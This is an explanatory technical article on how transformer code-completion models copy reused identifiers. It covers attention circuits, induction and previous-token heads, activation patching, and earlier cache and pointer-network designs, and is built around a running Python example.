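# Induction and copying heads for identifier reuse in code completion

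## How a code model predicts a name it has already seen

Code completion suggests the next stretch of code as a programmer types in an editor. Most current systems use a transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models. Much of what they need to suggest already appears in the project, because programmers reuse *identifiers*, the names they make up for variables, functions, classes, arguments and attributes. A model can't learn an identifier in training if someone invented it afterward, so it has to take the name from the text it receives. It can do this with its attention heads, which carry information from one place in a text to another. A *copying head* raises the score of the token it attends to. The best-known kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it.

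Most research on these heads used English prose or synthetic sequences. Few studies have tested them on code, where a result from prose is at best a good guess until someone repeats the experiment.

### What the model receives

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The editor picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, building the suggestion one token at a time.

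Developers of a code completion system choose how much of the file the model receives. *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* (2020) describes a system that gave the model the 100 tokens before the cursor and combined its output with static analysis, which uses the program's types to determine which names are valid at that point. With that window, no attention head can copy an identifier last used 150 tokens ago. Context windows have since grown enormously, so finding the right earlier line has become a separate problem.

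A model that reads left to right does not normally see the code below the cursor. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) changed this by cutting a span out of the middle of a training document and moving it to the end. The model still predicts from left to right, but it reads the text that follows the missing span before it predicts the span itself. The researchers found that this did not harm ordinary left-to-right generation across a wide range of model sizes. With this *fill-in-the-middle* training, a name that occurs only further down the file is also available to copy.

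The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. It then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) compares three open code models with vocabularies of about 49,000 tokens (StarCoder2), 151,000 (Qwen2.5-Coder) and 262,000 (CodeGemma). A byte-level tokenizer can represent any name because it can always fall back on bytes, but it splits rare names into more pieces. These pieces needn't match the meaningful parts of the name. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (2020) gives the example of `array_inner_product`, which may become `array`, `_`, `in`, `ner`, `_`, `prod`, `uct`.

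Spaces also make a repeated name harder to match. Tokenizers often join a space to the word after it. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) illustrates this with the GPT-2 tokenizer, in which " is", including the space, is one token. The same name can therefore start with a different token after a space than after an opening bracket, and a mechanism that relies on an exact earlier match of the current token will miss the earlier use.

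Copying a name still depends partly on the model's training. Chizhov and colleagues trained small code models of 100 million parameters, picked out the 646 tokens whose internal vectors looked least trained, and prompted the model to repeat each one. With ordinary byte-pair encoding, the model gave 640 of the 646 requested tokens a probability below 1%. In StarCoder2, 44% of the tokens most suspected of being undertrained were whole or partial variable and function names, which the tokenizer had presumably picked up from a few repetitive projects. So an unusual name split into several common tokens may well be easier to copy than one that has its own token.

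### One file, several routes to the same answer

The following Python file is constructed, and will serve as the running example.

```python
from accounts import LoginUser

zkfc_ugi = LoginUser(config)
owner = zkfc_ugi.get_short_name()
log.info("starting controller")
label = zkfc_ugi.
```

The name `zkfc_ugi` comes from `zkfcUgi.getShortUserName()`, a Java test case in *Structural Language Models of Code* (2019). Its first part, `zkfc`, never occurred in that model's training data. In this illustration, the tokenizer splits `zkfc_ugi` into `zk`, `fc`, `_`, `ugi`, and `get_short_name` into `get`, `_short`, `_name`, though a given tokenizer may split them differently. The cursor is after the last dot, so the next token should be `get`.

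A model could predict `get` by copying, since `get` followed the last time `zkfc_ugi.` appeared. It could instead look up the class. `zkfc_ugi` is a `LoginUser`, whose methods are defined in `accounts.py`, but this only works if the editor has put that file into the context. (Completing code using evidence from other files in the project is called *repository-level completion*.) Or the model could recall an API from its weights. Programmers who work on Hadoop, a widely used data-processing framework, habitually write `ugi` for the class `UserGroupInformation`, which has a similar method, and a model trained on a lot of public code has quite possibly seen it. Finally, the model could guess from syntax alone, since a method or an attribute comes after a dot and many methods begin with `get`.

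We can't tell from a correct completion which of these happened, and more than one may have. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review evidence that a single model combines memorised fragments, statistics of short word sequences, shallow rules of thumb and more sophisticated mechanisms.

A better test is to change line 4 to `zkfc_ugi.fetch_short_name()` and leave `accounts.py` unchanged. A model that copies should then propose `fetch`, while one that relies on the class definition, its memory of Hadoop or the general popularity of `get` should still propose `get`. The result shows which route dominates, but not where in the network the copying takes place.

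### The residual stream and the attention head

Each token position has a vector called the *residual stream*. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless a layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

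At the end of the example file, the stream starts as the embedding of a dot. Apart from any position signal, this is the same vector as at the dot in `log.info`, and it contains no information about `zkfc_ugi`.

Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so it can transform information already at the final dot but can't fetch anything from line 4. Only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model with no layers, which can only learn which token tends to follow which. So the model can only reuse a name that its weights don't contain by using attention heads, whatever else the network does afterwards.

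A head works as follows. From the residual stream at the current position it computes a *query*, and from every position up to and including the current one a *key* and a *value*. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, and an output matrix turns the sum into a vector which goes into the residual stream at the current position. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$ (as a row vector) and $d_h$ for the width of the head. In the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, slightly simplified:

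$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The query and key matrices occur only as the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, called the *QK circuit*, which determines which positions the head reads. The value and output matrices occur only as the product $W_V W_O$, called the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head writes from those positions.

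An attention head computes where to attend separately from what to write. Once the weights are fixed, what it writes from a position depends only on the residual stream at that position, not on the position that receives the result. Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this in models with one attention layer, where a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

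At the final dot in the example, a useful head would put most of its attention weight on the `get` in line 4 and write a vector that favours `get`. Writing that vector is the job of the OV circuit, and it is easy and apparently common. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads had OV circuits that mostly raise the score of whatever token they read, according to a summary measure that they call strong evidence but not proof. Attending to the right token, which is the job of the QK circuit, is harder. Because `info` also follows a dot, the head can attend to `get` instead only if the stream at `get` already holds a record of the variable before it and the stream at the final dot holds a record of `zkfc_ugi`. Other heads, in earlier layers, have to put those records there.

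After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an *unembedding* matrix to produce a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum (up to a normalising step), with a separate contribution from every head and every feed-forward network. One can therefore calculate how much a particular head added directly to the logit for `get`.

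Usually the better quantity is the *logit difference*, the score of the correct next token minus that of a chosen wrong one:

$$z_{\text{get}} - z_{\text{fetch}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{get}}}{p_{\text{fetch}}}$$

A logit difference of 2 makes `get` about 7.4 times as probable as `fetch`. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as the information that a method name belongs here, cancels out. Raw probabilities are more misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same 2-point change in a logit can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

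### Finding out what a head does

A head at the final dot may put 90% of its attention weight on the `get` in line 4 without being the copying head, so plotting attention weights isn't enough to identify which head does the copying.

The head may be copying `get`, but the attention plot shows only its QK circuit. The OV circuit might write only that a method call comes next, not which method. Its output might be too small to matter much even when the attention weight is high, since attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, as Ferrando and colleagues note. It might even make `get` less likely; Heimersheim and Nanda mention heads that consistently work against the correct answer. By the middle layers, the residual stream at `get` also holds a lot of other information, so a head that attends there may be using some of that instead. Measuring what the head contributes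 requires intervening on it.

*Ablation* sets the head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures how the model's predictions change. If the logit difference between `get` and `fetch` collapses, the head mattered, but ablation doesn't show what information it contributed. The head may have carried the method name, the fact that the file is in Python, or the fact that a dot needs a method after it, and ablation removes all of these at once. Later layers also don't normally receive zeros, so some of the damage may come from the intervention itself.

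*Activation patching* is more selective. It replaces an internal activation with the one from a changed input, and the choice of change determines what the experiment can detect. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the method as three passes through the model. In the example, the first pass would run the original file and store the activations. The second would run the version with `fetch_short_name` and record the logit difference. The third would run that version again, but replace one head's output at the final dot with the stored output from the original. With invented numbers, if the difference is +3 for the original file, −2 for the changed one and +2 after the patch, that head has restored 4 of the 5 points. Both files are in Python and have a method call after the dot, so neither fact can explain the result.

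Patching in the other direction, from the changed file into the original, tests whether the head is *necessary* for the right answer rather than *sufficient* to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If two heads both carry `get` to the dot and either is enough, breaking one changes little, while restoring either one brings `get` back. An experiment that only breaks heads one at a time will therefore miss both. If the prediction needs two pieces of information together, restoring one does not bring back the right answer, but breaking either one makes the prediction fail. Ablating an important head may also cause only a modest drop because other components partly compensate. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed.

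The logit difference can also mislead here. The changed file gives `fetch` a high score to begin with, so a patch that merely scrambles the model will lower `fetch` and improve the difference without any copying of `get`. Looking at the two logits separately avoids this mistake. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that different metrics and ways of changing the input can lead to different conclusions about the model. The worked examples in these guides are mostly English sentences about landmarks and people. The method applies unchanged to code, but the guides' findings about particular heads may not hold there.

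Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two files, so the change of input needs the most thought. Swapping `get` for `fetch` finds the components that carry the method name. To find out how the model picked line 4, one would keep the method and change the variable, so that line 4 reads `hdfs_ugi.get_short_name()`, and compare the model's scores for `get` and `info`. The head that copies `get` should show up in both experiments, while a head that only records which variable comes before the dot should show up only when the variable changes.

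## Copy mechanisms built into code completion, 2012–2020

Engineers were building copying into code completion systems before transformers existed, because code repeats itself and the neural networks of the time could not output a name missing from their vocabulary. The experiments in this section all used Java, JavaScript, Python or Dart code.

### N-gram models and the cache

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured the repetitiveness of code with *n-gram models*, which predict a token from the n − 1 tokens before it. A trigram model (n = 3) does this by counting:

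$$p(a_3 \mid a_1 a_2) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(a_1 a_2 a_3)}{\mathrm{count}(a_1 a_2\, *)}$$

The asterisk stands for any token. A correction called smoothing keeps sequences that the model has never seen from getting a probability of zero. To score a model on a text of $N$ tokens, the researchers used *cross-entropy*, the average number of bits of surprise per token:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(a_i \mid a_{i-2}\, a_{i-1})$$

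A model with a cross-entropy of 3 bits is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 8 equally likely tokens, while 8 bits corresponds to a choice among 256. For English text, cross-entropy was about 10 bits when the model used only single-word frequencies and fell below 8 when it used longer sequences. For ten Java projects it fell much further, typically to between 3 and 4 bits and sometimes below 2.

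Hindle and colleagues tested whether Java's rigid syntax accounts for the regularity of Java code by training a trigram model on each of ten projects and testing it on the other nine. Each model did worse on the other projects than on held-out lines from its own, so some of the regularity is specific to each project. But they picked the held-out lines at random, so many came from files that the model had partly seen. The comparison can't separate habits shared across a project from names repeated within one file.

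The journal version of *On the Naturalness of Software* describes a test of the trigram model inside Eclipse, a Java editor. When six suggestions were shown, adding the model's proposals to Eclipse's own gave 33–67% more correct suggestions for tokens of up to six characters, but only 3–16% more for tokens of seven to fifteen. The researchers attribute this to programmers giving short names to things they use everywhere, and these names dominate the counts. A long name used in only one file, like `zkfc_ugi`, gets the least help.

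Tu and colleagues (2014) dealt with local names by adding a *cache*, a second n-gram model that counts only sequences in the nearby code. *On the “naturalness” of buggy code* (2016) explains that the combined model gives more weight to the cache the more often the current prefix has occurred in it, and otherwise falls back on the global counts. One weight that behaves this way is $H_c/(H_c + \gamma)$, where $H_c$ is the number of times the prefix is in the cache and $\gamma$ is a constant. In the running example, with each name treated as one token, the prefix at the cursor is `zkfc_ugi` followed by a dot. This prefix has occurred once before, in line 4, where `get_short_name` followed. With $\gamma = 1$ the cache gets half the weight, so `get_short_name` gets a probability of at least 0.5, even if no other project contains it. The developers of CACHECA, an Eclipse plug-in with a cache of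 this kind, reported that combining it with Eclipse's own suggestions more than doubled their accuracy.

An induction head follows the same rule, but here people wrote it by hand. The rule needs an exact match, so if line 4 used a different variable of the same class, the cache would have no suggestion for that prefix. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) refined what counts as "nearby". They observed that the structures around a local name tend to repeat within its scope, the part of the program where the name is valid, and argued for nested models in which inner scopes can use counts from the scopes around them.

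### Names outside the vocabulary

Unlike a cache, the recurrent neural networks that researchers turned to next could not store arbitrary strings. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size vector, the *hidden state*, that summarises everything so far. Its last layer assigns a probability to each word in a fixed vocabulary. A huge vocabulary makes this layer require a lot of computation, so developers kept only the most frequent words and replaced the rest with a single "unknown" token.

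Out-of-vocabulary words are a bigger problem in code than in prose because developers can create any identifiers they like, as *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) points out. In *Code Completion with Neural Attention and Pointer Networks* (2017), Li, Wang and colleagues counted about 2.6 million distinct values (names, literals and operators) in a collection of JavaScript files and 3.4 million in a Python one. With a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent values, 7% of the values to predict in JavaScript and 11% in Python were unknown. With a vocabulary of 1,000, the shares rose to 20% and 24%.

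For the example file, suppose that the vocabulary lacks `LoginUser`, `zkfc_ugi` and `get_short_name`. The network then receives something like this:

```python
from accounts import UNK

UNK = UNK(config)
owner = UNK.UNK()
log.info("starting controller")
label = UNK.
```

At the cursor, the model can at best predict `UNK`, which is useless to a programmer. The input also loses information, because the class, variable and method names all become `UNK`.

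### The pointer mixture network

Li and colleagues' *pointer mixture network* predicts either a word from the vocabulary or a position in the recent code. If it predicts a position, it inserts the name at that position.

The network reads a program as a syntax tree flattened into a sequence. It keeps its hidden states for the last 50 tree nodes, $m_1, \dots, m_{50}$, to use in predicting the next value.

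First it compares its current hidden state $h$ with each stored one, and turns the scores into attention weights:

$$e_j = v^{\top}\tanh(W^m m_j + W^h h) \qquad\qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(e)$$

The model then uses these weights twice. First, it takes a weighted average of the stored states to get the context vector $c$, which it uses in computing a distribution $w$ over the vocabulary. Second, it uses the weights unchanged as the pointer distribution, so $\alpha_j$ is the probability of copying the value at position $j$.

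Finally, a learned gate decides how far to trust each of the two:

$$s = \sigma(W^s[h; c] + b^s) \qquad\qquad y = [\,s\,w\,;\ (1-s)\,\alpha\,]$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the gate $s$ between 0 and 1, and the semicolons join one list to the end of another. The network picks the largest entry in the combined list $y$. If that entry corresponds to a word, the network outputs the word. If it corresponds to a position, the network copies from that position.

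With invented numbers for the last line of the example, again treating each name as one token:

| Candidate | Probability within its own list | In $y$ if $s = 0.3$ | In $y$ if $s = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word `info` | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| all other words together | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| the position of `get_short_name` in line 4 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| all other positions together | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

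The network copies the method name when the gate is at 0.3 but proposes `info` when it is at 0.7, even though the pointer has found the right position. So the network has to learn when to copy as well as which position to copy from.

Because $y$ lists positions separately, a repeated name's probability is split among its occurrences. If `get_short_name` appeared at two positions with weights of 0.4 each, and $s$ were 0.5, each position would get 0.20 and rank below `info` at 0.25, even though the name's total is 0.40. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by always marking the most recent occurrence as correct during training.

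They compared an LSTM (a standard kind of recurrent network), an LSTM with attention, and an LSTM with both attention and the pointer. The third column of the table gives the share of values that were unknown but occurred among the last 50 nodes, which is the most the pointer could add.

| Data and vocabulary size | Unknown values | Unknown but within reach | LSTM | With attention | With pointer |
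|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, 1,000 | 20% | 8% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 73.2% |
| JavaScript, 10,000 | 11% | 3.7% | 75.8% | 78.1% | 78.9% |
| JavaScript, 50,000 | 7% | 2% | 78.6% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Python, 1,000 | 24% | 9.3% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| Python, 10,000 | 16% | 5.2% | 66.3% | 68.4% | 68.9% |
| Python, 50,000 | 11% | 3.2% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 70.1% |

The pointer raised accuracy in every comparison, but by only 1.5 points with the smallest vocabulary and 0.3 or 0.4 with the largest. These gains were roughly a fifth of what was possible in JavaScript and less in Python. More than half of the unknown values were out of the pointer's reach, because it could copy only from a window of 50 nodes, while the average program had about 1,000 nodes in JavaScript and 600 in Python. The accuracy figures also cover operators, literals and the empty values of purely structural nodes (the most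 common value), so they are a poor measure of how often the network predicted identifiers correctly.

To test whether any pointer would help just by giving the network a chance at unknown names, Li and colleagues replaced the learned pointer weights with random ones. With a 1,000-word vocabulary, accuracy fell to 71.4% in JavaScript and 64.8% in Python, slightly below the network with no pointer. The learned weights evidently pointed to the right positions at least some of the time.

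An earlier design, the *sparse pointer network* of Bhoopchand and colleagues (2016), pointed to Python identifiers whether or not they were in the vocabulary. *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* lists the network's accuracy as 63.2% for the first suggestion and 82.6% for the first five, but warns that such studies are hard to compare because they count different kinds of tokens.

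Bhoopchand and colleagues' wider target looks sensible because few repeated tokens are unknown names. *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* also reports that in open-source Dart code, 59.8% of keywords, identifiers and literals repeated one of the previous 100 tokens, but only 3.3% were repeats of a name outside a 100,000-token vocabulary, or about one repeat in eighteen. Li and colleagues trained their pointer only on unknown names; if a repeated name was in the vocabulary, the correct answer in training was always the vocabulary entry. The rest of the network therefore had to predict any reuse of ordinary names like `config`.

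The Dart system used a small second network instead of a pointer. This network estimated the probability that the next token would repeat any of the last 100, and the system shifted that much probability onto those tokens, including the unknown ones. The network's predictions of a repeat were right 90.5% of the time, and it detected 90.7% of actual repeats. It estimated only whether a repeat was coming, so the main model and static analysis chose among the candidates.

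### Copying parts of names

A pointer that copies whole names can't write `setBalance` in a file that contains only `getBalance`. *Structural Language Models of Code* describes a system that can. It splits names at their capital letters and, for each candidate $w$, adds up three kinds of evidence before the softmax:

$$s_w = s_{\text{gen}}(w) + \sum_{\text{names equal to } w} s_{\text{copy}} + \sum_i \ \sum_{\text{names whose } i\text{th part is } w} s_{\text{copy},i}$$

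The first term is the ordinary vocabulary score, the second scores copying a whole name, and the third scores copying one part of a name. Here `set` would come from the vocabulary and `Balance` from the second part of `getBalance`. The formula sums over all occurrences, so repeated uses of one name add their scores instead of competing as they do in Li and colleagues' network.

The model encodes the path through the syntax tree from a possible copy location to the gap as a vector. It scores the location by comparing this vector with one for the gap itself, using a learned matrix. An attention head's QK circuit compares two positions in much the same way, but uses only the residual streams, without a syntax tree.

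The researchers tested the model on Java methods with one expression removed. They left out all cases in which the missing expression occurred word for word elsewhere in the method, so the model could reuse names but never a whole expression. With copying and a vocabulary of only 1,000 name parts, its first suggestion was exactly right in 18.0% of cases. Without copying, but with 25,000 name parts to compensate, it was exactly right in 10.7%. The share of suggestions with the right structure, ignoring names, also fell from 39.1% to 30.6%.

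Choosing the right name remained hard. When the first suggestion had the right structure but some wrong content, only a single name or literal was wrong in 74% of cases. In one case, the model wrote `thisValue == thisValue` where the programmer had compared `thisValue` with `thatValue`, although both names were available to copy.

### Subword tokens and the end of the copy module

Byte-pair encoding removed the unknown-word problem because a model can spell a new name from pieces already in its vocabulary. However, the model must predict several pieces correctly in a row, whereas a pointer could copy the whole name with one correct prediction.

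In 2020, subword models still seemed too slow to some engineers. *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* works through a favourable case, a list of 56 suggestions whose names each take three pieces, counting an end marker. Producing the list takes 28 separate predictions, so the model would have to make each one in about 3.6 milliseconds to respond within 100. The system described in the paper, which ran on programmers' own machines, averaged 109 milliseconds per prediction. The researchers still thought subword models were well worth exploring.

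Subword tokens also cast doubt on what the pointer results had shown. In *Code Completion using Neural Attention and Byte Pair Encoding*, Arkesteijn, Saldanha and Kostense (2020) argued that Li and colleagues' pointer improved accuracy only because it could sometimes predict unknown names, while the scoring counted every unknown name as an error for the network without a pointer. The table above supports the point about scoring. In JavaScript with a 1,000-word vocabulary, the network without a pointer could not have scored above 80%, while the one with a pointer could have reached 88%. The random-pointer test shows that the pointer had learned something useful, but not that it would help a network that can already build every name from subword tokens. The Java experiment leaves the same question open, because no vocabulary built from the training data could contain a new name part like `zkfc`.

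Arkesteijn and colleagues, three students at Delft University of Technology, ran the missing comparison on Python code. With byte-pair encoding, their network reached 69.9% accuracy without a pointer and 58.0% with one, and they concluded that subword tokens could replace the pointer. The evidence is weak because they trained on less than 5% of their data and suspected that their pointer implementation was not ideal. A faulty pointer may well explain the 12-point drop. They also compared their Python results with Li and colleagues' JavaScript figures of 80.6% and 81.0%.

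Subword tokens may make a separate copy module unnecessary. Even without the pointer, Li and colleagues' network could attend to `get_short_name` in line 4, but its output layer had no entry for that name. In a transformer with subword tokens, the output layer has an entry for every piece of every name in the context, so a copying head can raise the logit for `get` and then for each later piece in turn.

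That lets a transformer copy names without a pointer, but its design doesn't assign copying to any particular head. In Li and colleagues' network, an engineer could read the gate and pointer weights to see whether a name was copied and from where. A transformer has no such gate and may have hundreds of heads, so it is harder to tell which of them, if any, do the copying.

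## Induction heads: copying what followed last time, 2021–2022

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied the weights of a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks, and worked out how it copies tokens from earlier in its input. A *previous-token head* in the first layer recorded at each position which token came just before. Several *induction heads* in the second layer used these records to find and copy the token that had followed the current one last time.

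### How the two heads work together

Suppose the programmer in the running example has accepted `get`, so that the last line reads `label = zkfc_ugi.get`. The next token should be `_short`, which followed `get` in line 4. The two heads produce it as follows:

1. From every position, the previous-token head attends to the position before and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The stream at `_short` in line 4 now holds both the token `_short` and a record that `get` came before it.
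2. At the end of the last line, the induction head computes its query from the current token, `get`. Its keys depend on the records rather than on the tokens themselves, so the best match is the position of `_short`.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the token `_short` at that position and writes a vector that raises the logit for `_short`.

After the model appends `_short`, the same steps produce `_name` and then the opening bracket. The two heads can therefore copy a name of any length, even one that never occurred in training.

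One layer isn't enough for this. In a one-layer model, the stream at position $j$ holds only the embedding $e_j$ of the token there, so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ (before scaling) is

$$s_{ij} = e_i W_Q W_K^{\top} e_j^{\top}$$

The token before $j$ doesn't appear in this formula, so `_short` gets the same score whether it followed `get` or `set`. A previous-token head in an earlier layer changes the stream at $j$ to $e_j + e_{j-1}P$, where $P$ is that head's OV matrix. If we leave the query as it was, the score gains a second term:

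$$s_{ij} = e_i W_Q W_K^{\top} e_j^{\top} + e_i W_Q W_K^{\top} (e_{j-1}P)^{\top}$$

With suitable weights, the second term is large whenever the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this *K-composition* because the output of one head enters the keys of another. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the same point about a minimal two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on synthetic pairs of items and labels. Before the first layer runs, the token to copy and the repeated token share no information.

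One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. They attend to earlier tokens that often come next in the training data. Elhage and colleagues found a variant of this that works across different tokenizations of a word. Their tokenizer had a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads, on reaching "R", attended to the earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph". In code, a head like this could help by linking an identifier after a space to the same identifier after a bracket.

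In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe testing the two-head account in other two-layer models without feed-forward networks. They replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's usual benefit to the predictions remained. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the benefit. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches, plus the first token in the text, preserved about 65%. Including matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's benefit unexplained.

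Some induction heads may not need a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds each token's position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves that copy's position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Models that keep position information out of the residual stream can't do this.

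### From a match to a higher logit

Cut the example down to ten positions, and suppose that `_short` has a match score of 4 and the other nine have a score of 0. After the softmax, the weight on `_short` is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 9e^0} = \frac{54.6}{63.6} \approx 0.86$$

and each of the others gets about 1.6%. In a longer file, the same score buys much less. With 999 other positions at 0, `_short` would get only 5% of the weight, and its score would have to rise to about 8.7 to get back to 86%. The weights must also sum to 1 when nothing matches. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text, and do nothing.

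The head's direct effect on the logit of a token $t$ is a weighted sum over the positions it reads. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, with $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix:

$$\Delta z_t = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O W_U)_t$$

Suppose the head would add 5 to the logit for `_short` if it put all its weight on that position. With 86% of the weight there, it adds 4.3. If the rest of the network gave `_short` a probability of 2% and the other logits stay the same, the probability rises to about 60%.

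An induction head that matches only one token can't distinguish `get` from `info` at the final dot. If both positions have a score of 4 and the other eight have 0, each of the two gets 47% of the attention weight. If the OV circuit also copies both tokens equally well, their logits rise by the same amount. To break the tie, the head has to match `ugi` as well as the dot. Olsson and colleagues often observed induction heads that match several preceding tokens, but researchers only later studied in detail how models choose among several matches.

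### What the induction score and the eigenvalue test miss

Analysing weights becomes much harder in large models with feed-forward networks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (*prefix matching*), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (*copying*). Random tokens rule out heads that attend to whatever usually comes next in English or Python.

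To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged the attention from each token to the tokens that had followed its earlier copies. This average, now usually called the *induction score*, runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the QK circuit, so a high score doesn't show that the head copies anything. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that scored well but lowered the logit of the attended token.

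*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both criteria to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The top 5% on each criterion contained about 51 heads, but only 7 heads were in the top 5% on both. The count also depends on the threshold. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) used the attention score alone, with a threshold of 0.3, and counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

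A high score also does not show how much the model relies on a head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, where chance would give about 0.011. The models with higher scores did not benefit significantly more from context, although eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship. Disabling the feed-forward network in the same layer did about as much damage as disabling the best induction head, or more. *Copy-Paste Language Models* also tested models with a separate copying component, similar to the pointer networks of 2017. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, even though the rest of the network had only 4 induction heads.

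Elhage and colleagues had used a different test for copying, one that needs only the weights. Multiplying the embedding matrix $W_E$, the OV circuit and the unembedding matrix gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$M = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is the amount that attending to token $s$ adds to the logit of token $t$. In a perfect copying head, the large positive entries would all be on the diagonal, where $s$ and $t$ are the same. A table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers summarised it by its *eigenvalues*. An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted set of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the set raise their own logits as a group. The summary measure is

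$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

It equals 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and is close to 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many negative as positive eigenvalues.

A head can get a perfect result and still fail to copy a particular token. With a vocabulary of just `get` and `fetch`, an OV circuit might give this table:

| Token attended to | Change in logit for `get` | Change in logit for `fetch` |
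|---|---|---|
| `get` | −1 | +3 |
| `fetch` | −2 | +4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the measure equals 1. Yet when this head attends to `get`, it promotes `fetch`. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that positive eigenvalues show only that the head copies on average. The test also assumes that the head reads plain token embeddings, but in a deep model, the residual stream at `get` contains much more than the token's embedding by the time it reaches a middle layer. Because the test covers only the OV circuit, it doesn't measure where the head attends.

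### Evidence from training and ablation

Olsson and colleagues asked how much of *in-context learning* comes from induction heads. They used the term to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in average loss (the cross-entropy of the previous section, in natural-log units called nats) between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 transformers, saving copies of each throughout training. Some were small, with one to six layers, with or without feed-forward networks, and others were full-scale models with up to 13 billion parameters.

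In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or somewhat earlier in the small models. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct 500th token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor the improvement.

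The predictions changed as one would expect if the models had started to copy. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". In code, the same tendency would favour repeating `log.info` where the programmer wants `log.warning` for the first time.

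The timing could still be a coincidence of a particular kind. Perhaps the models were learning to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads were only one result. To test the connection more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before, in a proportion learned in training:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

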